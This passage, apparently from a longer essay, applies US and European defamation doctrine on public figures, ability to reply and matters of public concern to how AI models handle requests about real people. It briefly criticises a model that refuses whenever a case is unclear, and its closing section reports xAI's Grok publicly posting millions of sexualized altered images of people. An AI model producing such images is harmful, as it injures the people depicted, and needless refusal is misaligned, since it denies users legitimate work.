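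That objection is strong against a tier that includes every official, even a town councillor. It is weaker against the Court's later, narrower category, because *Hutchinson* requires regular access to the media that existed before the falsehood. But that requirement applies to public figures, not public officials, so it doesn't help the councillor. The legal scholar Aaron Perzanowski has argued that courts should look directly at a plaintiff's access to corrective speech.

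Public figures may be dissatisfied even when they have excellent access to the media. Alan Dershowitz, who defended President Trump at his 2020 impeachment trial, sued CNN for $300 million for cutting part of an answer he gave there. He said the edit made him seem to argue that a president could commit illegal acts to win re-election without facing impeachment. According to Fortune (2026), CNN answered that it had aired his full remarks live and had twice invited him back to explain them. Few private people would get such an offer, which supports the comparison in *Gertz*. But Dershowitz evidently did not think the airtime had repaired the harm.

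Access to the media also depends on other people's willingness to provide it. The *Rosenbloom* plurality suggested that states worried about people who cannot respond should help them respond, and noted that some states had right-of-reply laws. Florida's law required a newspaper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, used it to demand space in the *Miami Herald*. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because the government may not tell editors what to print. On the same day, 25 June 1974, the Court decided *Gertz*, in which it relied on public figures' access to the media.

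Defenders can answer that the two decisions are consistent. *Gertz* describes what public figures can usually do in practice, and Tornillo himself could still give speeches, print leaflets or talk to another paper. The *Tornillo* decision also restricts only governments, so an AI company is free to let people dispute what its chatbot says about them. A company that relied on the access argument would have good reason to do so, but it could not attach a reply to a chatbot answer that a user had copied and published elsewhere.

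Another problem is that fame and power don't always go together. A reality show contestant may be recognisable to millions and have no influence over anything important, while the official who awards a city's building contracts may be unknown to almost everyone who lives there. The *Rosenbloom* plurality similarly argued that Walker's fame came from events unrelated to the riot, and that the public would have been just as interested in his campus speech if an unknown student had given it.

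Defining the tier's members by role can deal with some of this. The contracts official would qualify because of their responsibility for public affairs, and the contestant only for what they chose to do on the show. Film stars are harder to place because they can reply and have sought attention, but the need to scrutinise power hardly explains why a model should repeat gossip about their marriages on less evidence. A sensible developer would therefore apply the tier to satire about film stars and criticism of their work, but not to rumours about their lives outside it.

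### Thomas, Gorsuch and the Court in 2026

The most prominent critics of *Sullivan* today are Supreme Court Justices Thomas and Gorsuch. Each wrote a dissent when the Court declined to hear *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021), in which the son of a former Albanian prime minister had sued over a book that linked him to corrupt arms dealing. The lower courts treated him as a public figure, and he lost because he could not show actual malice.

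Thomas argued that the standard has no basis in the text, history or structure of the Constitution. He also asked why people who expose themselves to a greater risk of becoming victims should lose the remedies that other victims have. His objection is fair, since a cyclist accepts some danger by riding in traffic but can still sue a careless driver. Accepted risk therefore justifies looser rules only when combined with the public's interest in scrutiny, which is strong for a prime minister and weak for a singer.

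Gorsuch was more concerned with how publishing had changed. In 1964 fairly few newspapers and broadcasters reached most of the public, and many employed editors and fact-checkers. Now anyone can publish to a huge audience without checking anything. He argued that the actual malice standard rewards this, because a publisher who never investigates a story never learns of a reason to doubt it. He also worried that social media can turn private citizens into public figures overnight, and that some people are famous in one part of the media but unknown elsewhere.

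The two justices have not persuaded enough colleagues to hear a challenge to *Sullivan*. The Court turned away Dershowitz's challenge on 29 June 2026, when only those two of the four justices needed voted to hear it, according to the National Constitution Center's *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*. The center's *Another challenge to a landmark Supreme Court free press decision* explains that the lower courts had found that CNN made mistakes but did not act with actual malice. In *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.*, Justice Thomas (2026) repeated his constitutional objection and wrote that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims to damages. Techdirt welcomed the refusal and called the suit a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to burden critics with legal costs. Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court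 won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million defamation suit against CNN* that the majority gave no reasons. *Sullivan* therefore remains the law, but the refusal does not show that the other seven justices agree with it.

Gorsuch's objection matters more to a developer than Thomas's constitutional one, because a developer can adopt looser rules for public figures whether or not the Constitution requires them. If a model may write any accusation against a public figure unless it has reason to doubt it, then a model that never searches will write more accusations than one that does. The editor of *American Opinion* benefited in the same way from knowing nothing about Gertz. A developer could avoid this by having the model search before it writes a serious factual accusation against anyone, and apply the looser rule only when the search neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

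## The case for measuring a person's ability to reply

A status tier uses fame as a sign that someone can answer back, but people often have one without the other. A retired minister may be famous but have no staff, while an unknown person may run the website that most of their town reads. If the ability to reply is the reason for the tier, a rule could be based on that ability instead of fame.

Perzanowski (2006), then a law student at Berkeley, proposed in *Relative Access to Corrective Speech* that American courts do roughly this. Perzanowski thought *Gertz* came from a time when almost everyone who could reach the public was a publisher or broadcaster. Any of them could drown out a private person, so the Court only had to consider who the plaintiff was. By 2006 the defendant could be the *New York Times* or someone who had left a comment on an obscure blog, and a private plaintiff had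 to prove the same degree of fault against either.

*Gertz* called accepted risk the more important reason for its rule, so Perzanowski had to explain why a new test should rest on access. One argument is that accepted risk only weakens a plaintiff's claim to protection, whereas a reply also adds to public debate, which the First Amendment exists to encourage. The other is that American law often expects people to help themselves before they turn to a court. Someone who sues over a broken contract, for example, can't recover losses they could have avoided. The comparison with contracts is imperfect, because a buyer who finds another supplier at the same price has lost nothing, but when a person denies an accusation of fraud, some readers usually still believe it.

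### What a court would compare

Under Perzanowski's test, plaintiffs would have to prove actual malice unless the defendant had so much better access to the relevant audience that a reply would not work. A court would weigh four factors, none decisive on its own.

The court would start by comparing each side's means of communication. A personal website is a poor way to reply to a television network, but two people on the same message board are evenly matched. The court would consider the channels open to the plaintiff after publication, including media access that came only from the alleged libel, because a reply always comes afterwards. The Supreme Court did not count such access in *Hutchinson*.

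The court would also compare how well known the two sides are. This factor favours negligence only when the defendant is much more famous than the plaintiff.

The next factor is access to the people whose opinion matters to the plaintiff's reputation. Suppose the *New York Times* wrongly reports that an Arkansas ornithologist, who says he has found a woodpecker long thought extinct, made up his credentials. He can't reach most of the paper's readers, but he runs a blog popular with birdwatchers, whose good opinion he needs. Perzanowski thinks the ornithologist might therefore have to prove actual malice, even against the *Times*.

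Finally, the court would consider how each side handled the chance to reply. A publisher would have a stronger case if it had invited the subject to respond, and stronger still if the subject had declined. A subject who tried in good faith to correct the record would have a better claim to the easier standard, but damages would then cover only the harm that the reply could not undo. This would give publishers a reason to hear the subject's side early, perhaps before publishing.

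An ordinary person facing a broadcaster does fairly well under this test. In 2005 a Fox News contributor read out a California family's address on air and wrongly said that terrorists lived there, and the family received violent threats. In a hypothetical suit modelled on this case, the family would only have to prove negligence, because they could not reach Fox's viewers. If the accusation had appeared on a message board instead, they would have to prove actual malice, since they could reply there within minutes. Perzanowski adds that they would probably have to prove actual malice against Fox too if the network had offered them airtime and they had accepted. This last result is the least convincing, because an interview would not make the family's address private again.

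A celebrity who sues the owner of a small website would have to prove actual malice, as now. The comparison is closer when the defendant is a national broadcaster, but Perzanowski sets the fame factor so that stars cannot avoid proving actual malice just by suing someone bigger. He excludes public officials from the test, so they would always have to prove actual malice over their official conduct, however few people had heard of them.

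### The same facts, a different rule

In *Private or Public?* (2011), Kosseff also started from the spread of online publishing but reached a simpler conclusion. Kosseff proposed abolishing the distinction in *Gertz* between public and private figures and making every plaintiff prove actual malice.

Part of the argument is that ordinary people can now reply publicly to what is said about them. Anyone with an internet connection can start a free blog, many newspapers let readers comment under their stories, and a correction can appear at the top of an online article instead of at the bottom of page two. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a town councilman identify an anonymous critic who had posted about him online, partly because the councilman could answer on the same site, almost at once, and reach the same readers.

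Kosseff thinks the argument from accepted risk is no longer persuasive either, because hundreds of millions of people have posted details about themselves on social networks and so have, in a sense, sought attention. That stretches the idea of seeking attention too far, since someone who posts holiday photographs has not joined a public controversy.

The complaint that courts are inconsistent is stronger. They have disagreed about whether bank presidents, restaurant owners and college coaches are public figures. One court treated the coach of a men's basketball team as a limited-purpose public figure, and another treated the coach of a women's team as a private person. A blogger often has no lawyer to predict how a court will rule and no insurance if the prediction is wrong, while a large newspaper may have both. Kosseff reports that the average award to plaintiffs who won at trial since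 1980 was $556,000.

The three approaches compare as follows. The entries show what the plaintiff would have to prove.

| Dispute | *Gertz* | Perzanowski | Kosseff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private family against a national broadcaster | Negligence in most states | Negligence | Actual malice |
| Private family against a message-board user | Negligence in most states | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Ornithologist with a blog against the *New York Times* | Negligence in most states | Possibly actual malice | Actual malice |
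| Celebrity against a small website | Actual malice | Actual malice | Actual malice |

Kosseff admits that most personal blogs have few readers, but expects the opportunity to reply to be roughly in proportion to the harm. A lie on a small blog does limited damage, and a lie in the *New York Times* makes people curious about the victim's answer. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a rumour in a parents' group chat may reach only 60 people and still be impossible to answer for someone who isn't in the group. Nearly everyone can now publish a reply cheaply, but that is of little use if the people who heard the rumour don't see it.

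Both writers wanted to protect speakers, and Perzanowski expected the test to make more plaintiffs prove actual malice. A developer who wanted to use capacity for rebuttal as a reason to be more careful about a schoolteacher would be applying the same measure for a different purpose, and would need to know more about what that capacity consists of.

### The parts of capacity for rebuttal

To reply to a claim, a person first has to learn of it. Perzanowski assumes that the victim of a message-board post has read it, and accepts that the test gives people some duty to watch over their own reputations. That duty is reasonable for a company with a press office. But a private person may search for their own name once a year, and the search will not find a private message or a chatbot's answer.

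The subject also needs somewhere to publish an answer, which is the part of replying that the internet has improved most. Kosseff also points to firms that charge a monthly fee to fill search results with favourable material about a customer, which helps people who can pay.

The remaining parts of the ability to reply are reaching the same audience, being believed, and answering safely and affordably. Philosophers have studied all of these in work on counter-speech, which means answering harmful or false speech with more speech instead of suppressing or punishing it. They mostly write about hate speech and political misinformation, so their conclusions apply to a defamed individual only by analogy, but the analogy is often close.

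It is harder for a person to reach the people who heard a claim than to reach the same number of other people. In *Counterspeech*, a survey of this work, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) note that some harmful speech circulates in places that outsiders can hardly enter. People who reply online often can't tell in advance who will read their reply. For example, a singer's denial of a rumour may reach ten million fans but not the forum where the rumour started.

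A reply that reaches readers may still fail because they don't trust the person who makes it. As Cepollaro and colleagues explain, people have authority in some domains and lack it in others, and in a polarised society there may be nobody whom all sides believe. Some conspiracy theories even include an explanation of why critics would deny them. Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, points out that hate speech can itself take away the standing its targets need to answer it. An accusation of dishonesty works in much the same way, because a councillor who says "I took no bribe" is saying what a guilty councillor would also say.

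The wording of a reply may matter too. Lepoutre builds on the philosophers Mary Kate McGowan and Robert Simpson, who argue that it is easier to put an idea into a conversation than to get it out. A flat denial repeats the accusation and keeps people thinking about it. Lepoutre therefore recommends "positive" counter-speech, which states a truth incompatible with the falsehood without repeating the falsehood. The councillor might publish the bids for the building contract and show that the cheapest one won. Fraser (2023) disputes this explanation of why counter-speech fails, and argues that other explanations lead to different practical advice. Even if Lepoutre is right, positive counter-speech favours subjects who have records like the council's. Few people can produce a document proving, for example, that they never hit a child.

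Even a successful correction may not repair a person's reputation. Cepollaro and colleagues distinguish between harm from false information and harm from negative feeling, which can outlast the correction. A parent may accept that a teacher did nothing wrong and still ask to move their child to another class. With some speech, there is no false belief to correct. The Spoke's *More Speech To Remedy Harmful Speech*, an essay that doubts counter-speech as a blanket strategy, gives the example of a man who shouts racist abuse at a woman on her way to work. The abuse can cause stress and anxiety that no fact she could point out would remove.

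The same example shows why safety belongs on the list, since the woman would have to answer a hostile stranger in the street. Online, a reply can attract a mob. Replying also takes time, and sometimes money for a lawyer. Cepollaro and colleagues describe a double disadvantage, in which people harmed by speech must attend more closely to it and then answer it. Lepoutre cites evidence that targets of hate speech rarely respond. A rule that counted every unused channel as an available reply would badly overestimate these people's ability to reply.

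### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how some of these parts combine. The numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from any study.

Remaining believers = N × b × (1 − r × e)

N people saw the claim, and a share b of them believe it. A reply reaches a share r of the believers, and a share e of those it reaches drop the belief.

| | Celebrity | Unknown person |
|---|---|---|
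| Audience (N) | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Share who believe the claim (b) | 5% | 50% |
| Believers before any reply | 50,000 | 100 |
| Share of believers the reply reaches (r) | 40% | 5% |
| Share of those who drop the belief (e) | 50% | 50% |
| Believers after the reply | 40,000 | 97.5 |

The celebrity's reply changes the minds of 20% of the believers and the unknown person's only 2.5%, so by this measure the celebrity is eight times better at replying. But even after both replies, about 410 times as many people believe the lie about the celebrity. Ability to reply, audience size and the damage each believer does are separate quantities, so a rule based only on the first can't determine who is worse off.

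The damage per believer may differ greatly. If 40,000 strangers think slightly less of a film star, she may sell a few fewer tickets. If the 97 or so people who still believe the lie about a teacher include the head of the school and most of the parents, the teacher may lose a career. The teacher suffers more in total only if each of these people does, on average, more than about 410 times as much damage as each of the film star's believers. An employer could easily do that much damage, though probably not every parent could.

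The formula also shows the limits of a better channel. If the unknown person could reach 40% of the believers, as the celebrity does, 80 of the 100 would still believe the claim. Because r and e multiply, a reply that convinces nobody leaves the number of believers unchanged, even if it reaches everyone. Someone who never learns of the claim, or is too frightened to answer it, has an r of zero no matter how many channels they have.

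The model leaves out some things that would make replies look worse, including damage people do before the reply arrives, such as cancelling a contract, and people who first hear of the accusation from the denial. Suppose the celebrity's reply reaches another 500,000 people who had not seen the claim, and 1% of them decide it is probably true. That adds 5,000 believers and cancels half of what the reply had gained. Experiments on corrections can help estimate e in practice, but the model's main lesson doesn't depend on its exact value.

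### Who is the other speaker?

Perzanowski's test compares two parties, and the second party isn't obvious when an AI model is involved. When a claim originates with the model, the natural candidate is the company. A leading AI company is better known than nearly all the people its model describes, and its products reach far more people than those individuals do. By that comparison, almost everyone would deserve the stricter standard.

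A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the company's total reach is a misleading measure of the answer's audience. Counting only that reader would also be misleading, because the model may repeat the same error to many users. It matters more whether the person described can reach whoever read the answer, and normally nobody can. A film star doesn't know who asked about her any more than an accountant does. She has some advantage, since newspapers may report her denial and the model may find it in a later web search, but she can't reply in the conversation itself. By this measure, the gap between famous and unknown people is much smaller for a model's own claims than for a newspaper's. This test therefore gives developers little reason to be less careful about the facts of a celebrity's life.

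Perzanowski would count it against a publisher if it deliberately hid a statement from its victim. AI companies keep conversations private for the sake of their users, not to prevent replies, but the person discussed is just as unable to see what the model wrote. A company could make up for some of this under the fourth factor by letting people dispute what its model says about them and having the model mention their answer when the topic comes up again. This would give the company a better claim to the looser standard under the test. The company would also take on part of the burden of replying, much as Lepoutre suggests that governments should answer hate speech so that its targets don't have to.

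When a user requests content about a real person, the user decides who will read it. The subject may be able to reply directly under a post on a neighbourhood forum with open comments, but may not find out about a leaflet or a message to their employer until it is too late to respond. An AI assistant can ask where a text will appear, as any writer would, because the length and tone depend on it. The user may change their mind or give a false answer.

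### The four requests again

A model should write a satirical monologue in which a head of government confesses to something, because the leader can reach far more people than almost any user who asks for one. Readers who recognise the joke don't need a rebuttal, so this reach matters only if someone shares the monologue without its label. The leader could then deny the confession to millions of people, but those who already distrust the leader might not believe the denial.

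The councillor is a harder case. A developer who copied Perzanowski's proposal exactly would give the councillor no extra protection for having a small audience, because the test does not apply to public officials. That exception is justified by the need to criticise people in office, not by their ability to reply. A rule based on ability to reply would depend on where the post will appear. If it will appear on a local blog that allows comments, *Doe v. Cahill* suggests letting the user speak and the councillor answer. The court in that case was dealing with postings about a councilman whom local readers already knew, and an accusation of bribery is harder to answer than an insult. The model could help by suggesting that the user ask the councillor for a response and include it. If the post is meant for a closed group, the model should write more cautiously and keep to what the user saw.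 Under Kosseff's rule, the venue would make no difference, and the model would write the post unless it had serious reason to doubt the accusation.

The schoolteacher in the crime story has little capacity for rebuttal, so the model should change the name. The teacher may never learn of the story, and can hardly write to every parent to deny being the murderer without spreading the idea further. The relevant-audience factor could still count against the teacher, as it did against the ornithologist, because the people who might recognise the teacher are colleagues, pupils and parents, and the teacher can probably talk to them more easily than the writer can. That factor therefore has to be weighed with the others.

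Measuring a person's ability to reply works best for someone who went viral once. A model that goes by status has to decide whether that person is still a public figure, although the fame may have lasted a week and the account may be gone. It can instead consider what the person can do today. Someone who turned the episode into a career has followers and perhaps a manager, while someone who went back to an ordinary job has neither. But when the model writes a summary about the person, it makes its own claims, and even someone with followers can't reach the user who asked for it. The model should therefore stick to reliable reports in both cases, and consider the person's current audience only when handling requested content, such as a parody or a critical post.

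### Unpredictability

Kosseff's evidence about inconsistent rulings is a problem for anyone who wants a finer measure. If courts can't agree on two categories of coach, they are unlikely to agree on four factors. Some of the factors also depend on events after publication, such as whether the subject gained a platform or turned down an interview, but a publisher has to decide how much to check before any of this happens. Justice Blackmun wanted a settled rule, so he would probably have disliked this test.

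Perzanowski answers that the present line between public and private figures is no easier to draw, and cites a judge who compared defining public figures to nailing a jellyfish to the wall. Courts also often apply copyright law's multi-factor fair use test without a trial. Because the new test would mostly help speakers, Perzanowski expects uncertainty about it to discourage lawsuits more than speech.

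That last answer doesn't work for AI, because no plaintiff is involved when a user asks a model for text. The model may simply refuse when a case is unclear, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the user. A developer would do better to break capacity for rebuttal into a few fixed questions, such as whether the subject could find the text and whether they have a regular way to reach its readers, and to apply them only to serious factual accusations. If the answers are unclear, the model could treat the subject as unable to reply and limit the text to what the user can support. Two similar requests would then usually get similar treatment. The model might still answer the questions wrongly, but the errors would come from gaps in its information about people rather than from an unclear rule.

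### Penalising people who build an audience

Another objection is that the rule penalizes people for having an audience. A furniture maker might spend five years gaining 30,000 subscribers for her videos. A model following the rule might then help a stranger accuse her of fraud on weaker evidence than it would require to help accuse a competitor with no channel. Kosseff similarly worries that if having an online profile counts as choosing to enter public life, people who fear defamation might stay off social networks. The rule relies on people being able to reply, so it would be perverse if it discouraged them from using the platforms that let them do so.

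Subscribers count only if they are among the people who see the accusation. The furniture maker can use her videos to answer a hostile comment beneath one of them, but not a letter sent to her bank. The looser rule also wouldn't allow the model to write anything it had reason to think false. These limits reduce the penalty but don't remove it, because she would still get less protection than her competitor where her subscribers gather.

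A developer could use a person's ability to reply only to add protection. The model would apply one ordinary standard of care to everyone, and a higher one when the subject plainly could not answer. A furniture maker who built an audience would then lose some extra care, but would never fall below the ordinary standard. The drawback is that the ability to reply would no longer justify a looser rule for heads of government. A developer who wanted one would have to defend it by the public's need to scrutinise power.

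The test can also penalise people who have an audience and choose not to use it. Perzanowski would count a refused invitation to respond against the subject. That is fair to a politician who ignores a reporter's calls and later sues, but not to someone who stays silent because their last reply drew threats. A developer who borrowed this factor should not treat that person's silence as a missed chance to reply.

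## The case for judging the topic instead of the person

A rule could depend on the topic instead of the person. A model would write freely about matters of public concern, meaning topics of legitimate interest to the community, whoever is involved. It would take much more care over everything else, even when the subject is a head of government. This would help in cases such as a builder bribing a councillor for a contract. A rule based on public status gives the builder more protection as a private person, but nobody can describe the bribe properly without covering what both people did. A rule based on ability to reply has the same problem if the builder has no audience.

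### The *Rosenbloom* rule

American law briefly came close to adopting this view. Philadelphia police arrested the magazine distributor George Rosenbloom in 1963, and a police captain told the local media. A radio station twice reported that the police had seized "obscene books" before it began adding "reportedly" or "allegedly". A criminal jury acquitted Rosenbloom, and a libel jury awarded him $750,000, which the trial judge cut to $275,000. The U.S. Supreme Court left him with no damages. Justice Brennan's plurality accepted that he was a private person but still required him to prove actual malice, because the police campaign against obscenity was a matter of public interest.

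The plurality reasoned that people have as much need to know whether the police enforce the law properly when the person arrested runs a corner newsstand as when he is a famous distributor. It also objected that a rule based on status discourages discussion of public issues that involve private citizens, and encourages discussion of parts of famous people's lives that are not of public concern. The topic approach may therefore protect a film star's marriage better than a status tier does, though the plurality left open how much protection such private matters should get.

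Only three of the eight justices who took part signed that opinion. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that almost any human event could count as public, and that judges would have to decide "what information is relevant to self-government". He cited as a warning an older privacy case, in which a court had found public concern in the odd behaviour of a former child prodigy who badly wanted to stay out of public view.

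Three years later, in *Gertz*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court shared Marshall's worry and added that the test served neither side well. A private person caught up in a public issue could recover nothing without proving actual malice, despite having less access to the media than a public figure and having accepted less risk. A publisher who had taken every precaution might still owe damages if a judge later decided that the story was not of public interest. Requiring proof of negligence in those cases too would easily fix the problem for publishers. The problem for private people is harder to fix and remains the main disagreement between the two approaches.

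### How the topic returned

The U.S. Supreme Court brought the topic back into defamation law in *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), a case about a credit report. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet paid a 17-year-old student to review bankruptcy filings. The student attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the building firm Greenmoss, and the agency sent the error to five subscribers. Greenmoss's president found out only because the firm's bank mentioned it. He asked who else had received the report so that he could reassure them, but the agency refused to tell him. It sent the five subscribers a correction about a week later. A jury awarded the firm $350,000, mostly in punitive damages.

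The Court let the award stand. Justice Powell's plurality held that the limit *Gertz* had placed on punitive and presumed damages applied only to matters of public concern. Looking at the report's "content, form, and context", the plurality found that it was a private matter, since it served only the agency and a few customers who had agreed to keep it confidential. American law therefore now uses both measures. The plaintiff's status determines the degree of fault they must prove, and for private plaintiffs the topic also affects which damages they can win.

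A chatbot's answer about a small firm is more like this credit report than a newspaper article. It is a commercial product, it usually has one reader, and the firm doesn't know who that reader is. The topic test and the firm's ability to answer back lead to the same conclusion here, because the confidentiality that made the report private also kept Greenmoss from answering it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the topic mattered far more than the person targeted. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church, which believes that God punishes America for tolerating homosexuality, picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs including "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". The Marine's father, Albert Snyder, sued for emotional distress, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the judge reduced to $5 million. The Court set the verdict aside by eight votes to one.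 It defined public concern broadly, as "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community", and judged the signs by their dominant theme, even if a few were about the Snyders. It also found no earlier quarrel between the church and the family that talk of public issues might have been masking.

Justice Alito dissented because Snyder was not a public figure, only a parent who wanted to bury his son in peace. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Freedom of Speech* (2011), treats it as one of mixed public and private speech, and many requests to a model are mixed in the same way. The Court gave less guidance on such requests than it could have, because it called its holding narrow and declined to consider a web post in which a picketer denounced the Snyders directly.

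### McKechnie's argument

The law professor Douglas McKechnie (2013), in *The Death of the Public Figure Doctrine*, argues that the internet and decisions like *Snyder* have made *Gertz* outdated. In 1974 about 213 million Americans had three television networks and some 7,500 radio stations, and a private person who wanted to answer a broadcast might have had to hand out leaflets. Like Kosseff, McKechnie thinks the internet has removed that disadvantage. He would therefore have courts first ask whether the topic is a matter of public concern and, if it is, require proof of actual malice. He rejects Perzanowski's test as a minor adjustment to an obsolete assumption. McKechnie's proposal is narrower than Kosseff's, because someone who sues over a lie about a purely private matter would not automatically have to prove actual malice.

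McKechnie concedes that most websites and blogs reach only "nanoaudiences". He answers that the First Amendment promises people a chance to speak, not an equal chance of being heard, and that the Court in *Gertz* was worried only about unequal access. But the Court also referred to a "realistic opportunity to counteract false statements", which depends on whether replies work. His answer is even weaker for a developer, who is deciding whom a model might hurt, not what the Constitution guarantees.

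The argument from *Snyder* also has a gap. The lower court had found that the picketers' signs were not provably false, so the justices were protecting hurtful opinions rather than factual mistakes. McKechnie's prediction has not come true so far either. In 2026 a court still classed the basketball player Kai Spears as a private figure, and the two justices who most want to change the law would make it easier to sue. A developer could still start with the topic despite these problems.

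### The European balance

The European Court of Human Rights also starts with the topic, but then considers the person. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Court applies, protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10. Ó Fathaigh (2012) explains in *Grand Chamber seeks to clarify balancing of Article 10 and Article 8* that the Court gives the two rights "equal respect" and needs strong reasons to overrule national courts that have balanced them properly.

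On 7 February 2012 the European Court of Human Rights decided two German cases. *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* concerned holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. German courts had allowed a magazine to print one of them because it accompanied a report on the illness of her father, the reigning prince, and the Court accepted their decision. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany*, German courts had barred the newspaper *Bild* from reporting a television actor's arrest and conviction over cocaine, and the Court found a violation of Article 10. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Axel Springer and Von Hannover* (2012) puts it, privacy is not a "trump card", even against popular journalism.

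The Court weighed these criteria in *Axel Springer*:

| Criterion | How it applied to the actor |
|---|---|
| Contribution to a debate of general interest | An arrest and a conviction are public judicial facts |
| How well known the person is, and the subject of the report | He was famous for playing a police superintendent |
| The person's earlier conduct | He had discussed his private life in interviews |
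| How the publisher got the information, and whether it is true | The authorities had confirmed it, and nobody disputed it |
| Content, form and consequences of the publication | The articles mostly reported facts, with no sign of serious consequences for him |
| Severity of the penalty | Even a mild ban could discourage reporting |

5RB's *Axel Springer AG v Germany*, a barristers' case report, records that the contribution to public debate is the "initial and essential criterion", with fame as one of several other factors. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives much the same list, which does not include the ability to reply. The nearest criterion is the consequences of the publication, under which the Court may consider how widely a report circulated. The omission makes sense because both cases concerned accurate information, so there was no falsehood for a reply to correct. A false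 accusation would give a court more reason to consider whether the person could reply.

### A topic rule for a model

To apply a topic rule, a model would divide a request into claims and decide whether each one is about a public or a private matter. It would write a claim about a public matter, as harshly as the user liked, unless it had reason to think the claim false. For a claim about a private matter, it would include only what the user knows first-hand and needs to say, whether the person is a president or a shop assistant.

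If the rules depended on the topic, a post about a councillor could cover votes, expenses, building contracts and rudeness to constituents, and the model could rely largely on the user's account. The post could not speculate about the councillor's depression, marriage or children. Some private facts affect public work, however. If the councillor has missed a year of meetings, the model can write about the absence and any illness the councillor has announced, but it should not guess at a diagnosis. OpenAI's privacy rule already works partly like this, since it treats a mayor's office phone number differently from their personal one.

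The picketers had no earlier quarrel with Snyder, which suggests also checking whether the user has a private quarrel with the person they are writing about. If a user says they are divorcing the councillor and wants to add a paragraph on "fitness for office" that is all about the councillor's sex life, the public topic is a cover for a private attack. The model could keep the material about the council and drop the rest.

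For the satirical monologue, the topic rule permits any amount of mockery of the leader's policies, vanity or broken promises. It would not permit jokes about a daughter's eating disorder, although a status tier might allow them. A case like the Falwell parody is harder, because its content was sexual but it targeted a preacher's public moralising. The topic rule would probably permit it if it were judged by its dominant theme, as the Court judged the signs in *Snyder*.

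The bribery post is the best case for the topic rule. Corruption in office is clearly a public matter, so the model would write the post and could also name the builder. The councillor's small following would not matter, which will bother people who care about how well someone can answer back.

The model should change the schoolteacher's name in the crime story because the name contributes nothing to any public debate, even if the story is about violence in schools. The model would allow more latitude for a parent's complaint about how the same teacher runs a class.

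Someone who went viral once is a harder case, because what a model can say about them depends on what the episode was about. If they confronted a minister over hospital closures, the exchange is still part of a public debate and the model can summarise it. If they fell into a fountain, the fall is not a matter of public concern, even if millions watched it, and a model could describe the video without naming them.

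### Who decides what is public?

Courts have had great trouble distinguishing matters of public concern from private ones. Stern (2000), in *Private Concerns of Private Plaintiffs*, found that judges had produced no usable method in the 15 years after *Dun & Bradstreet*, and argued that they never would, because the distinction is inherently indeterminate. His example is a patient who tells a hospital administrator that her doctor "orders useless tests on people just to line his pockets". Public insurance pays for the tests, which suggests a public matter, but she is complaining to one person about her own treatment. Stern would drop the distinction from defamation law.

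When judges did apply a topic test, they found nearly every topic to be of public interest. Stern cites a count of more than 100 decisions from the *Rosenbloom* period, only 6 of which clearly found otherwise. In practice, media coverage was enough for a topic to qualify. A model that learned to apply the test this way would judge many requests backwards. It would treat a singer's divorce as public because thousands of articles mention it, and a landlord's broken boiler as private because none do, though the boiler matters more to the people in the building.

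One reply is that rules based on status also require judging the topic. To decide whether someone is a limited-purpose public figure, a court must first decide whether there was a public controversy, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with the Firestone divorce. The Court's plurality in *Rosenbloom* also thought that judges could recognise private matters, and that this was no harder than their other tasks in free speech cases. A model has one advantage over judges, because the topic is usually clear from the request, while the subject's fame and audience often are not.

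A developer could also publish a list of public and private topics, which a court can't easily do. Conduct in office, spending of public money, criminal proceedings, public safety and dealings with customers or tenants would count as public. Health, sexuality, family life and home addresses would count as private unless they clearly affected a public topic. Users would disagree with some entries, but they could see them and complain. Without a list, a company's model would decide case by case what its users may treat as news, and Marshall's worry about judges would apply to it with some force.

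### People who did not choose the topic

Spears shows how the topic rule can hurt a private person. A fatal shooting is a matter of public concern, so under *Rosenbloom* he would have had to prove actual malice against the *New York Times*. He might well have won nothing for what the paper called an honest mistake.

Supporters can answer that a public topic doesn't always require a name. Justice White, who agreed with the result in *Rosenbloom* for narrower reasons, pointed out that a report of an arrest often has to say whom the police arrested and why. The post about the councillor also needs a name, because the councillor's identity is its point. But a model can usually discuss an event without naming a witness, a victim's cousin or a bystander in a video. Supporters can also point to the European criteria, under which a court that has found a topic public still considers the person's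 role and conduct before deciding. A developer who borrows those criteria gives unknown people more protection, but no longer has a rule based on the topic alone.

Neither answer is enough when the accusation is about the private person. Suppose a user wants to tell a parents' group that a named teacher hit a pupil. Child safety is as public as any topic, and the accusation means little without the name, so a rule that judged only the topic would have the model write it on the user's word. The teacher could lose their career if the user is wrong. For serious accusations like this, the model could instead offer to write a report to the school or the child protection authorities, who can interview the pupil and hear the teacher's side.

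## The case for equal protection, and for stricter rules about famous people

Rules based on status, reach or topic suit factual claims, which the subject can at least try to answer. But denying that a faked nude photograph is real doesn't stop people from looking at it, even if everyone believes the denial. Supporters of equal protection conclude that the rules for some content should be the same whether the subject is a schoolteacher or a film star. Others want stricter rules about famous people, at least for realistic fakes, because a convincing fake video of a president can mislead a whole country.

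### What Grok produced

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. Interest grew on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

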